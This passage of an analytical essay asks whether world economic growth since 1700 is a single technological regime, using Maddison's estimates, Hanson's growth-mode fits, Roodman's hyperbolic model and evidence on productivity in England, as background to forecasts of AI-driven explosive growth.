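# Is world economic growth since 1700 one technological regime, and how likely is a new one soon?

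## World growth since 1700 and the argument for a single regime

Economic historians broadly agree that the world economy has grown far faster since about 1700 than it did before, and that its growth rate has risen more than once since then. They disagree about how to count those rises. One view treats all growth since 1700 as a single episode that still depends on innovations from its early decades. On that view, changes on this scale have happened only twice in human history, with the arrival of farming and then of industry, so a third within a few decades looks unlikely.

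Much of the recent interest in this count comes from people who want to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) assessed the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its present rate, at some point before 2100.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. To add up the output of different countries, economists convert each currency into international dollars, a hypothetical unit that buys what one US dollar buys in the United States in a chosen base year (Our World in Data, *Global GDP over the long run*, 2025). Gross world product was about $180 trillion in 2025, measured in 2021 prices, according to World Bank data.

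The growth rate is the percentage by which this total rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years the total takes to double at its current growth rate. At 3% a year, output is 1.03ⁿ times as large after n years, so it doubles when 1.03ⁿ = 2. Solving for n gives ln 2 / ln 1.03 = 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer. At 0.2% a year, this shortcut gives 350 years.

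Gross world product can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. For most of history, nearly all of the growth came from population. According to the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, world population rose fourfold between the years 1000 and 1820, while average income rose by only about 50%.

### World growth from antiquity to 2026

Most long-run figures for world output derive from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) estimated output and population for a series of benchmark years, and the rows up to 2001 in the table below are based on those estimates. The row for 2000–2025 uses World Bank data. The last two rows use figures that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt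 threaten outlook* (2026).

| Period | Growth of gross world product (% a year) | Doubling time at that rate (years) | Population growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | about 5,400 | 0.01 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 460 | 0.10 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.20 | 345 | 0.16 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 133 | 0.46 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 75 | 0.40 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 33 | 0.80 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 38 | 0.93 |
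| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 14 | 1.93 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 23 | 1.62 |
| 2000–2025 | 3.4 | 21 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 20 | – |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 | 23 | – |

The IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027. The three datasets use different base years and country weights, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between the later rows means little.

Maddison's successors at the University of Groningen have kept revising the estimates. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022. Building one continuous world series still requires splicing several sources. Our World in Data uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the 2023 release, and uses the last database Maddison completed for earlier years. Even an up-to-date series therefore depends on Maddison's own judgement for the centuries in which the modern period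 is supposed to begin.

### How the early figures come about

Maddison warned that his estimates involve more conjecture before 1820. Population is the best-documented part. China's bureaucracy kept registers for more than two thousand years, and demographers have reconstructed England's population year by year back to 1541. Income is much harder to estimate. For many places and centuries, Maddison chose a plausible income per person and multiplied it by the population.

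His tables show this. India has 75 million people and an income of $450 a head, in 1990 prices, in both the year 1 and the year 1000. Eastern Europe and Latin America have $400 a head in both years. China stays at $600 from 1500 to 1820. China and India together made up about 47% of world output in 1700, so for nearly half the world economy the early growth rates of output are just population growth rates.

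These incomes are guesses based on some evidence. Maddison used the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000 as a clue, reasoning that a country can feed more townspeople only if its farmers produce a surplus. Between the years 1000 and 1800, that share rose from almost nothing to 10.6% in Western Europe, and from 3% to 3.8% in China. These figures suggest that incomes rose in Europe and stayed roughly flat in China. But Maddison also named three historians, Paul Bairoch, Susan Hanley and Kenneth Pomeranz, who judged the relative standing of Asia and Europe very differently.

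The other widely used series, by the economist Brad De Long, reaches back to one million BC. According to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, De Long started from estimates of past population and inferred income per person from the rate of population growth, using a linear relation that seems to hold when people are poor. Income hardly changes under this method, so this series too is mostly a history of population. Any pattern in world output before 1700, whether a smooth acceleration or a sudden step, therefore largely reflects guesses about how many people were alive.

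### The two recent growth periods

A growth period is a span of years with a roughly steady growth rate. People who look for such periods in the modern record tend to find two. The first begins in the early 18th century and is slow by present standards, and the second begins around 1900 and is several times faster. When Hanson fitted a sum of exponentials to De Long's series, the best fit had one term that doubled every 58 years and became the largest in about 1730, and another that doubled every 15 years and overtook it in about 1903.

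Maddison's figures show a similar pattern when averaged over long enough spans. Gross world product grew by about 0.65% a year from 1700 to 1870 and by about 3% a year from 1913 to 2001, between four and five times as fast. The rate varied considerably within those spans. It dipped in the era of the two world wars and the Great Depression, peaked between 1950 and 1973, and then fell back to around 3%, where it has roughly stayed.

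When growth appears to step up depends on how the record is divided. The OECD's *The World Economy* divides it at 1820 and 1950 and reports growth of 0.3% a year before 1820, 1.6% from 1820 to 1950 and 3.9% from 1950 to 1998. Those three figures alone give no reason to place a step at 1700 or 1900.

The date of 1700 has the weaker support in world data. Growth rises from 0.20% a year in 1500–1700 to 0.52% in 1700–1820, but population growth accounts for almost all of the later figure, and output per person rose by less than 9% in those 120 years. In Maddison's tables, China's population grows from 138 million in 1700 to 381 million in 1820 while its output stays at $600 a head, and this accounts for 45% of the increase in world output. China's population then shrinks slightly by 1870, which lowers world growth. Outside China, growth is 0.2% a year in 1500–1700, 0.4% in 1700–1820 and 1.4%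 in 1820–1870, so it still accelerates, but later and more sharply than in the world totals.

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which uses newer data, likewise acknowledges pockets of growth before 1820 but has the world economy as a whole accelerating only after that year, with average income rising nearly fourteenfold by 2020. This is consistent with an 18th-century start, because new methods of production that took hold in a small part of Europe could have mattered enormously for later growth while barely changing the world total, which was dominated by Asian farming. The case for 1700 therefore has to rest on evidence from individual countries and the history of technology.

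### The argument in four steps

Here, a growth regime means one or more periods whose growth has the same underlying source. A transition is a change from one regime to another that grows many times faster. Grouping means counting the slower growth after about 1700 and the faster growth after about 1900 as one regime.

1. Growth since about 1700 still rests on innovations of that time.
2. The slower period after 1700 and the faster one after 1900 therefore share a source and belong to one regime.
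3. The record of human history therefore holds only two transitions, one to farming and one to industry.
4. The record therefore gives little ground for expecting a third transition within the next few decades.

The argument has no canonical text. Its parts turn up separately, often in the work of people who reject the conclusion.

Growth statistics bear on the first step only indirectly, because a growth rate does not show what caused it. Testing that step requires evidence about which inventions present-day production depends on, when they appeared, and whether later inventions extended them or were fresh starts. The most obvious opposing view divides the modern era into several industrial revolutions. Robert Gordon argues in a column on VoxEU, a site for economic research and commentary, that the great inventions of the second revolution, including electricity, were more important than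 anything that has come since. If Gordon is right, 20th-century growth was fast because of inventions made long after 1700. A defender of the single-regime view can reply that electricity itself came from habits of organised invention that were already forming in the 18th century. This reply has some force, but it changes the meaning of "innovations" from particular machines to a general way of producing new ones, and that looser meaning makes the first step harder to test.

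The second step, grouping, matters most because it decides whether a fourfold or fivefold rise in the growth rate marks a new regime or the maturing of an old one. If the rise around 1900 counted as a transition of its own, the record would hold three transitions, the last two only about two centuries apart, and another in the 21st century would fit that spacing quite well. Part of the evidence is statistical, namely whether a curve with two separate modern periods fits the data better than a curve with one gradual rise. Hanson found the 58-year term hard to interpret and suspected that it served only to smooth the passage from farming to industry, which favours grouping. The growth rates of individual countries are also relevant, because the world average can accelerate as growth spreads to more countries, without any new source of growth.

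The third step counts transitions, which assumes that growth changed in distinct steps. The main alternative is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so that output would in theory become infinite at a finite date. On that view the Industrial Revolution was one stretch of a long continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports, from a very crude analysis, that the Industrial Revolution falls almost perfectly on trend when doubling time is plotted against the size of the economy. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examined several datasets on pre-modern growth, found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend, and concluded that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. The early output figures are mostly population guesses,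 so neither result deserves much confidence. The 20th century is better documented, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth in that century fell well behind the accelerating trend. This is evidence against simply extending the hyperbolic curve into the future, but it doesn't settle what happened before 1900.

Many people who accept something close to the third step do not accept the fourth. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford (2025) recognises only three basic modes of production in history, those of the stone, agricultural and industrial ages, which gives the two transitions the argument needs. Crawford still thinks AI is the best candidate for starting a fourth age, but expects it to take decades to transform most of the economy. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that if history turned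 out to be a series of distinct phases and not a continuous acceleration, the case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker but would survive. Hanson, too, used past growth modes to argue that a much faster one could arrive within a century.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure the wait between transitions. Farming lasted thousands of years before industry followed, while the industrial regime is only three centuries old. But gross world product grew about a hundredfold between 1700 and 2001, after less than quadrupling over the previous seventeen centuries. If transitions tend to come after a certain amount of growth rather than a certain number of years, the present regime is already well advanced.

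The fourth step can also be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim, that two past transitions give little reason to expect another soon, is fair. The stronger claim, that another is improbable soon, requires an estimate of how often transitions occur, and two cases are a poor basis for one. Other evidence, especially about whether some technology is now removing whatever has kept growth near 3%, could outweigh the evidence from these two transitions.

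## Fitting growth periods to the historical record

The statistical case for or against treating modern growth as one regime depends on comparing two curves, which Hanson fitted to the same data in his 1998 paper on growth modes and its 2000 revision. One curve has two modern growth rates, while the other has a single modern rate and a slow transition towards it.

### The data Hanson used

Hanson used 54 estimates of gross world product from two million BC to 2000, most of them De Long's. De Long inferred early incomes from population growth. According to a post on the economics site Equitable Growth, the ratio he used comes from the period between the early 19th century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*,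 doubts that a relation from the period when people were escaping subsistence also holds for earlier periods. The method gives a rise in income per person from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a fall from $467 to $453.

De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods matters more for the modern period. Official statistics miss much of the gain from such goods, so De Long (1998) "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four. De Long published a series without this factor, but Hanson used the one with it. Spread evenly over two centuries, a factor of four comes to about 0.7% a year. In Maddison's figures, the world economy grew by 0.93% a year between 1820 and 1870. The adjustment therefore nearly doubles the growth rate in the decades whose place is in dispute, and it adds an unmeasured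 step to the series at 1800. Roodman leaves it out, noting that goods were also becoming better and more varied before 1800.

For prehistory, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source of the half-million estimate and found that its figures for population density and inhabited area multiply to 9.65 million. The apparent error affects only the hunting era, but it suggests that the early estimates are unreliable.

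### The sum of four exponentials

A quantity with a fixed doubling time D grows as A·2^(t/D), where A sets its size. Hanson's first model adds four such terms:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + A₃·2^(t/D₃) + A₄·2^(t/D₄)

Hanson looked for the eight numbers that minimize the squared error in the logarithm of output. Using logarithms makes a 10% error count the same in 5000 BC as in 1950, which keeps the 20th century from dominating the fit. The growth rate of the sum of the four terms is the average of their growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so a fast-growing term has almost no effect while it is small and dominates as its share grows.

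| Term | Doubling time (years) | Date it became the largest term | Times the doubling time halved at this change | Doublings of output under this term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

Hunting is the first economic growth period, so Hanson compared its doubling time with that of animal brain size. The largest brain size in the fossil record doubled about every 34 million years.

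The fit is close, with an average error of 1.8%, and most of the deviations are waves that last 500 to 1,500 years. But the formula makes sense only as a description. It includes every term from the start, so Roodman remarks that, read literally, it implies the process behind industrial growth was already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. The term that doubles every 15 years would have been about 10,000 times smaller in 1703 than in 1903, and it keeps halving every 15 years further back.

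Unlike the terms for hunting, farming and industry, the 58-year term corresponds to no recognisable way of making a living, and Hanson put question marks in the table where its name should be. He suspected that it only smooths the transition from farming to industry. It would be needed for this because a plain sum makes the transition too fast. When one term doubles every 15 years and the other every 860, the faster term's share of output rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in just under a century, but the real acceleration took at least twice that long. A sum with no term between farming and industry must therefore get a good part of the 18th, 19th or 20th century wrong, and when Hanson tried a sum of only three terms, it fitted visibly much worse. The fit of the four-term sum doesn't show whether the middle term marks a growth regime of its own or only smooths the transition.

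### One slow transition in place of two quick ones

Hanson's second model lets the speed of a transition vary. It replaces the plus sign with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can stand in for another, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. If x is the output of the old growth mode and y that of the new one, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of C is again a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. The weight on the new mode is w = y^a / (x^a + y^a), and the power a controls how quickly w moves from 0 to 1.

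- When a = 1, C is simply x + y, and w is the new mode's share of output. This is the ordinary sum.
- When a is large, C is close to whichever of x and y is bigger. Suppose y is 10% bigger than x. With a = 1 the new mode has a weight of 52%, and with a = 20 it already has 87%. The switch is nearly instant.
- When a is near 0, the weight stays close to one half over an enormous range. With a = 0.01, the new mode has a weight of under 52% even when y is a thousand times x. Growth then lingers near the average of the old and new rates, and the transition takes almost for ever. (Hanson describes this limit as adding the two growth rates, but they average.)

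With this formula three modes are enough, and there is no unnamed term.

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Date it overtook the previous mode | Times the doubling time halved | Doublings of output under this mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

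The power of 2.4 makes the change to farming sharp. Hanson attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, so that one way of life displaced the other. The power of 0.094 makes the change to industry very slow. Hanson's explanation is that the two modes helped each other, because better farming released workers for industry and farms used industrial technology. With these values, the weight on the industrial mode rises from 10% in about 1806 to 90% in about 2234. With a = 1, the same rise would take 40 years.

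This is a mathematical way of grouping growth in the 18th and 20th centuries as earlier and later stages of one transition towards a single rate, with no special status for 1900.

Grouping does not make the fit less accurate. The three-mode fit has eight free parameters (three sizes, three doubling times and two powers), the same number as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is slightly smaller, by 8.5%. If the errors at the 54 dates were independent and normally distributed, the data would be about 11 times as probable under the three-mode fit. But the errors come in waves that last for centuries, so they are far from independent, and the true ratio must be much lower. This comparison gives little reason to change a firm view either way.

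The three-mode fit is also awkward to interpret. If industry overtook the old mode only in 2020, then most of what people think of as the industrial economy, including the factories and railways of the 19th century, belongs mainly to the old mode. Hanson therefore looked for something that grew at the modern pace long before the world economy did, and found scientific publishing. The number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson offers this only as a weak hint that organised science drives the current mode. If it does, that favours grouping, because the source of 20th-century growth was already in place by 1750.

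The slow transition may also reflect only the spread of industry from country to country. Fitting a curve to the world total cannot rule this out.

### The pattern that grouping restores

Much of the appeal of three modes is that they make history look regular. In the four-term sum, the doubling time halves about 7 times at the change from animal brains to hunting (a roughly 150-fold speed-up in growth) and about 8 times at the change to farming (270-fold). It then halves 3.9 times in 1730 (15-fold) and 1.9 times in 1903 (4-fold). Together, the two modern changes make 5.8 halvings, or a speed-up of nearly 60-fold, which is much closer to the earlier two. The three-mode fit is more even still, with 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings.

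Dropping the unnamed term also makes the amount of growth more similar across modes. Output doubles 8.7 times under hunting and 7.5 times under farming, but only 3.2 times under the unnamed term. Without that term, according to the December 2000 version of Hanson's paper, each mode multiplies world output by a few hundred and grows about a hundred times faster than the one before.

A tidy pattern is a slight reason to prefer grouping. It consists of three numbers, one of which compares an economy with the size of animals' brains, and another of which depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that the world has never come close to. Hanson does not seem committed to the details either. His later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, treats growth between 1600 and 1900 as one smooth acceleration, as grouping requires, but it also treats the shift from foraging to farming as about equally smooth, which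 contradicts the fitted powers of 2.4 and 0.094.

### How the two fits have done since

To test both models, Hanson refitted them using only the data up to 1900 and calculated how much each predicted output would grow by 2000. The four-term sum predicted growth by a factor of 35 and the three-mode fit a factor of 22. The actual factor was 37. The three-mode fit gave almost the same eventual doubling time as with the full data (6.4 years against 6.3) but put the crossover in about 2060 instead of 2020.

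The 37-fold increase in world output includes De Long's allowance for new goods. Maddison's growth rates imply an increase of only about 17-fold over the same century, so the allowance roughly doubles the increase, adding 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. This amount has to be added to official growth figures before comparing them with De Long's.

The two fits give different forecasts for the years after 2000. The four-term sum implies continued doublings every 15 years, or growth of 4.7% a year. In the three-mode fit, growth rises from 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.8% in 2025 as the weight on the industrial mode increases, and it eventually approaches 11.6% a year, a doubling time of 6.3 years.

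| | Average growth, 2000–2025 (% a year) | Growth in 2025 (%) | Output in 2025 as a multiple of output in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Three-mode fit | 5.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual, official figures | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Actual, with 0.7 points added for new goods | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Both fits overestimated growth. On the like-for-like comparison, the four-term sum was too high by about half a percentage point a year, which is respectable for a forecast from a curve that starts two million years ago. The three-mode fit was off by more than twice as much. It also got the direction wrong, because growth has slowed. The IMF puts average growth at 3.7% for 2000–2019 and about 3.4% for 2024–2025, and expects it to stay a little above 3% in the medium term.

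Twenty-five years is a short test, and it includes two unusual shocks. World growth dropped to about zero in 2009 and turned negative in 2020 (Our World in Data). But the mismatch between the predicted acceleration and the data began about half a century ago, well before 2000. With Hanson's numbers, the three-mode fit has growth rising from about 3.7% in 1950 to 5.1% in 2000, whereas growth in Maddison's figures peaks between 1950 and 1973 and then falls.

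The fit of Hanson's model that groups all growth since 1700 also has world growth roughly doubling from its fitted 2025 rate of 5.8% over the next few centuries, without a new regime. Anyone who uses the model to support the single-regime argument but rejects this acceleration has to give the industrial mode a lower final growth rate. If recent growth, with the allowance for new goods, is already at that final rate, the industrial doubling time is about 17 years. The change from farming then amounts to 5.7 halvings, which breaks the pattern of about seven halvings per transition. All growth since 1700 can still be grouped together, but as a judgement about history that the curve does little to support.

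Both fits assume that a growth mode has a constant percentage rate, which may also be wrong. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) examines total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour, capital and land. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by similar absolute amounts, not similar percentages. Adding a constant amount to a growing total means its percentage growth rate falls. Gross world product also depends on population and investment, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that forecasts of steady doublings will tend to be too high.

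### A single curve with no regimes

The rival to all this has no modes. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate g depends on the level of output y:

g = s·y^B

If B is 0, the growth rate is a constant s, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. For any B above zero the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. To see why, write the same equation as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) and ask what happens to y^(−B), which gets smaller as output gets bigger. Its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt, which comes to −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line and hits zero on some date t*, and at that moment y is infinite:

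y = [sB(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

The time left at any point is 1/(B·g), so an economy growing by 1% a year with B = 0.5 has 200 years left.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population is now well below that curve, because its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Hanson's hyperbolic fit to world output reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for the four-term sum.

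That comparison is too harsh on the hyperbola, which has far fewer free parameters than a sum of four exponentials. An ordinary fit also treats each error as independent, but in an accelerating economy an early setback delays everything after it. Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model that allows for this by adding random shocks that affect all later growth. It also adds a constant rate of decay or appreciation to the equation. Simulations with the same starting point vary widely. Output explodes before 3000 BC in one of them and still hasn't by AD 5000 in others.

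Roodman fitted the model to a new series that builds on Maddison's figures and begins in 10,000 BC. The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability, not a forecast. Results are similar with other choices of data, and two versions that start a million years ago give dates of 2060 and 2041. AI Impacts got a similar exponent, between 0.5 and 0.75, from De Long's series without the allowance for new goods.

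Most of the historical record stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulations. On a suitably stretched graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. If that is the right way to see them, there are no distinct growth regimes to count, and the single-regime argument depends on counting them.

### Where the hyperbolic curve fails

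*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a test of the model that earlier curves lacked. For each of 14 dates, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths forward, and recorded the percentile at which the actual figure fell among them. If the model is right, the 14 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and be independent of one another.

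World output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of what Roodman's model predicts from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the predictions for those years use data on the earlier growth. If the model were correct, any particular three consecutive figures would all be that high about once in a thousand times. All four figures since 1990, by contrast, are low relative to the model's predictions. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

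Both failures are what we would expect if growth comes in regimes, because the growth rate would change unusually fast and then stay roughly constant. They do not show how many regimes there are, since with observations only at 1820, 1870 and 1913, one long acceleration looks much the same as two steps in quick succession.

The fit has worsened since 2019, when Roodman's data end. A smooth curve with an exponent of 0.55 that goes to infinity in 2047 implies world economic growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and more than 8% in 2025, which would raise output by about 55% over those six years. Growth of 3.5% a year would raise it by 23%, and the pandemic kept the actual increase below that. The fits by AI Impacts also overpredict growth, over a longer span. Applied to the economy as it stood at various times between 1300 and 1950, they put the growth explosion in the later part of the 20th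 century.

Growth has slowed before and then picked up, as Roodman points out, and he thinks nobody can tell whether the present slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so. The hyperbolic curve could therefore still describe the very long run, but it has a poor record of predicting growth a few decades ahead.

### Garfinkel's objection and Roodman's reply

The hyperbolic curve depends heavily on the early data, which Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* are too unreliable to support it. The hyperbolic view draws heavily on a 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations produce more ideas and so grow faster. As far as Garfinkel could establish, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

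Changing datasets does not help much, because Kremer, De Long and Roodman all take their ancient population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison also draws heavily on it for the period before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

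If growth was faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, then it was speeding up long before industry, as a hyperbolic curve requires. That comparison depends heavily on the estimated population in the year 1. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Garfinkel on most points, accepts that an error of a factor of 1.5 in that one figure could create or remove the pattern. Roodman's uncertainty range for the year 1 is plus or minus 75%. Roodman checked whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all the early figures together, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But that check doesn't cover the case where the figure for the year 1 is badly off and its neighbours are not.

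Garfinkel also ran a regression on only the population data up to 1700. The range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the pre-industrial figures are compatible with exponential growth even if one assumes they are accurate.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), while a forecast depends on whether B is above zero. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 already rules out strict proportionality. This correction is fair, but the regression up to 1700 doesn't settle the wider question in Roodman's favour.

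Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in this debate, including Hanson, says what pattern of errors their model allows. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any shape, so only a model that specifies its errors can fail a test. Roodman's did fail one. Roodman therefore conceded that growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. Roodman thinks the episodic view lacks a theory, meaning a simple equation that produces such jumps without having them built in.

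Christiano objects that the world economy has accelerated fairly continuously since 1500, a better-documented period, and that three plain exponentials fit this period very badly. Garfinkel replied that this doesn't test whether growth came in distinct periods. A change from farming to industry that took several hundred years, at different times in different places, would also look like continuous acceleration in the world total, and there is no reason why it should follow the sum of two exponentials. I think Garfinkel's argument is the stronger one here, although it has a drawback.

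If one long transition can look like continuous acceleration, then so can two, and we cannot tell from the world total whether the faster growth after 1900 was a new transition or the later part of one already under way.

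## One break or several: evidence from individual countries

World output can accelerate because the leading economies find a new source of growth, or because more countries take up an existing one. The two cases look alike in world totals but differ in data for individual countries. If world growth accelerated only because industry spread to more countries, each country should speed up once, at its own date, and the leading economies should show no second acceleration around 1900.

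### How spreading alone speeds up the total

Suppose the world consists of two groups of countries. Industrial economies grow by 3% a year and the rest by 0.3%, and neither rate ever changes. If s is the industrial economies' share of world output, world growth in percent is

g = 3s + 0.3(1 − s)

World growth is about 0.6% a year (0.30 + 0.27) when the share is 10%, and about 1.9% (1.80 + 0.12) when the share is 60%. Growth has more than tripled and the doubling time has fallen from about 120 years to 36, although no country has changed its pace and nobody has found a new source of growth.

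Even if no more countries industrialise, the industrial economies' share of output rises because they grow faster than the others. For the share to go from 10% to 60%, the ratio of industrial to other output has to rise 13.5-fold, from 1:9 to 3:2. The ratio grows by 2.7% a year, so this takes 98 years, or less if more countries industrialise in that time.

Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, simulated a fuller model in which technology spreads from country to country. The simulated trend in average world income growth matched the observed trend well.

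In the two-group example, world growth can never exceed 3%, the rate of the industrial economies, but actual growth averaged 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. Either the leaders sped up or the followers grew faster than the leaders for a while. The example also assumes that the industrial growth rate is constant, which is the point in dispute. According to *What Was the Industrial Revolution?*, income per head in Britain and the United States began to grow by roughly 1% to 2% a year in the first half of the 19th century and has done so ever since. This suggests a single regime, although the growth rate could have doubled within that range.

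### England from 1250 to 1870

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated total factor productivity in England over six centuries. Direct measures of output are poor for most of that time, so they worked from wages and population, which are much better documented. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the last, so wages fall as the workforce grows. In logarithms, their simplest version of this relation is

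w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l the number of workers, a productivity and φ a constant. The number α measures how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows. Anyone who knows w, l and α can work out how a has changed.

To estimate α, they used the Black Death of 1348, which killed workers for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They found an α of 0.7, which means that a 1% smaller workforce raises wages by about 0.7%.

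Between 1300 and 1450 England's population halved and wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by the 1630s both were almost back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher for the same number of people. Later in the 17th century wages and population began to rise together, which is a sign of growing productivity.

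Bouscasse and colleagues then added capital and the response of population to income. In their preferred version, they also let the importance of land change after 1760, which greatly affects the estimated size of the later acceleration.

| Version of the model | Productivity growth before about 1600 (% a decade) | About 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
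| With capital, constant role for land | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, changing role for land (preferred) | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The preferred rates are only about 0.2% a year for the middle period and 0.5% a year for the last one. Their 95% ranges are roughly 0.1% to 0.4% and 0.3% to 0.8% a year.

The evidence on land comes from rents. England's population and capital stock grew very rapidly after 1760, which should have made land scarcer and rents rise sharply. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have become less important to production. By these estimates, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution and by 0.29% in 1860.

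Coal and the steam engine are the likely reason. Draught animals and human workers need food, and firewood needs forests, so most energy once required land. Coal already supplied about half of the energy in England and Wales in 1700, before steam power had much effect. It grew from 84 petajoules that year to 1,689 in 1850, while all other sources together rose only from 85 to 146.

Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether to call this reduced dependence on land "productivity growth" is partly a matter of labels. But it matters more for counting regimes than the label suggests, because it changed what limited growth. In their model, rising productivity lifts wages, higher wages increase the population, and the larger population pushes wages back down. If land is as important as it was before industry, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages, and then they stop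 rising. Productivity growth of 6% a decade can raise wages 19-fold when land matters as little as it did by 1860.

The growth that began around 1600 could therefore have ended after a few prosperous centuries, like those of Song China, if later developments had not sustained it. This is a good reason to treat 1600 to 1810 as a prelude to the modern regime, or the early part of the transition, rather than as a full regime of its own.

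None of this evidence puts a break at 1700. The most likely date for the first break is 1600, with a 60% probability that it came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. The second date is weaker evidence of when growth changed, because Bouscasse and colleagues chose 1810 in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution. Their data end in the 1860s, so they cannot show whether growth changed again around 1900.

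Other historians interpret the early record differently. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British income per person grew slowly but steadily from 1270. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series. Their method relies on the strong assumption that employers in medieval England paid workers what they added to output, but a constant shortfall in pay would not affect the estimated growth. They also still find a break at about 1600 if they allow for people working more days a year from the 17th century on, as some historians believe they did.

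### One long move out of farming

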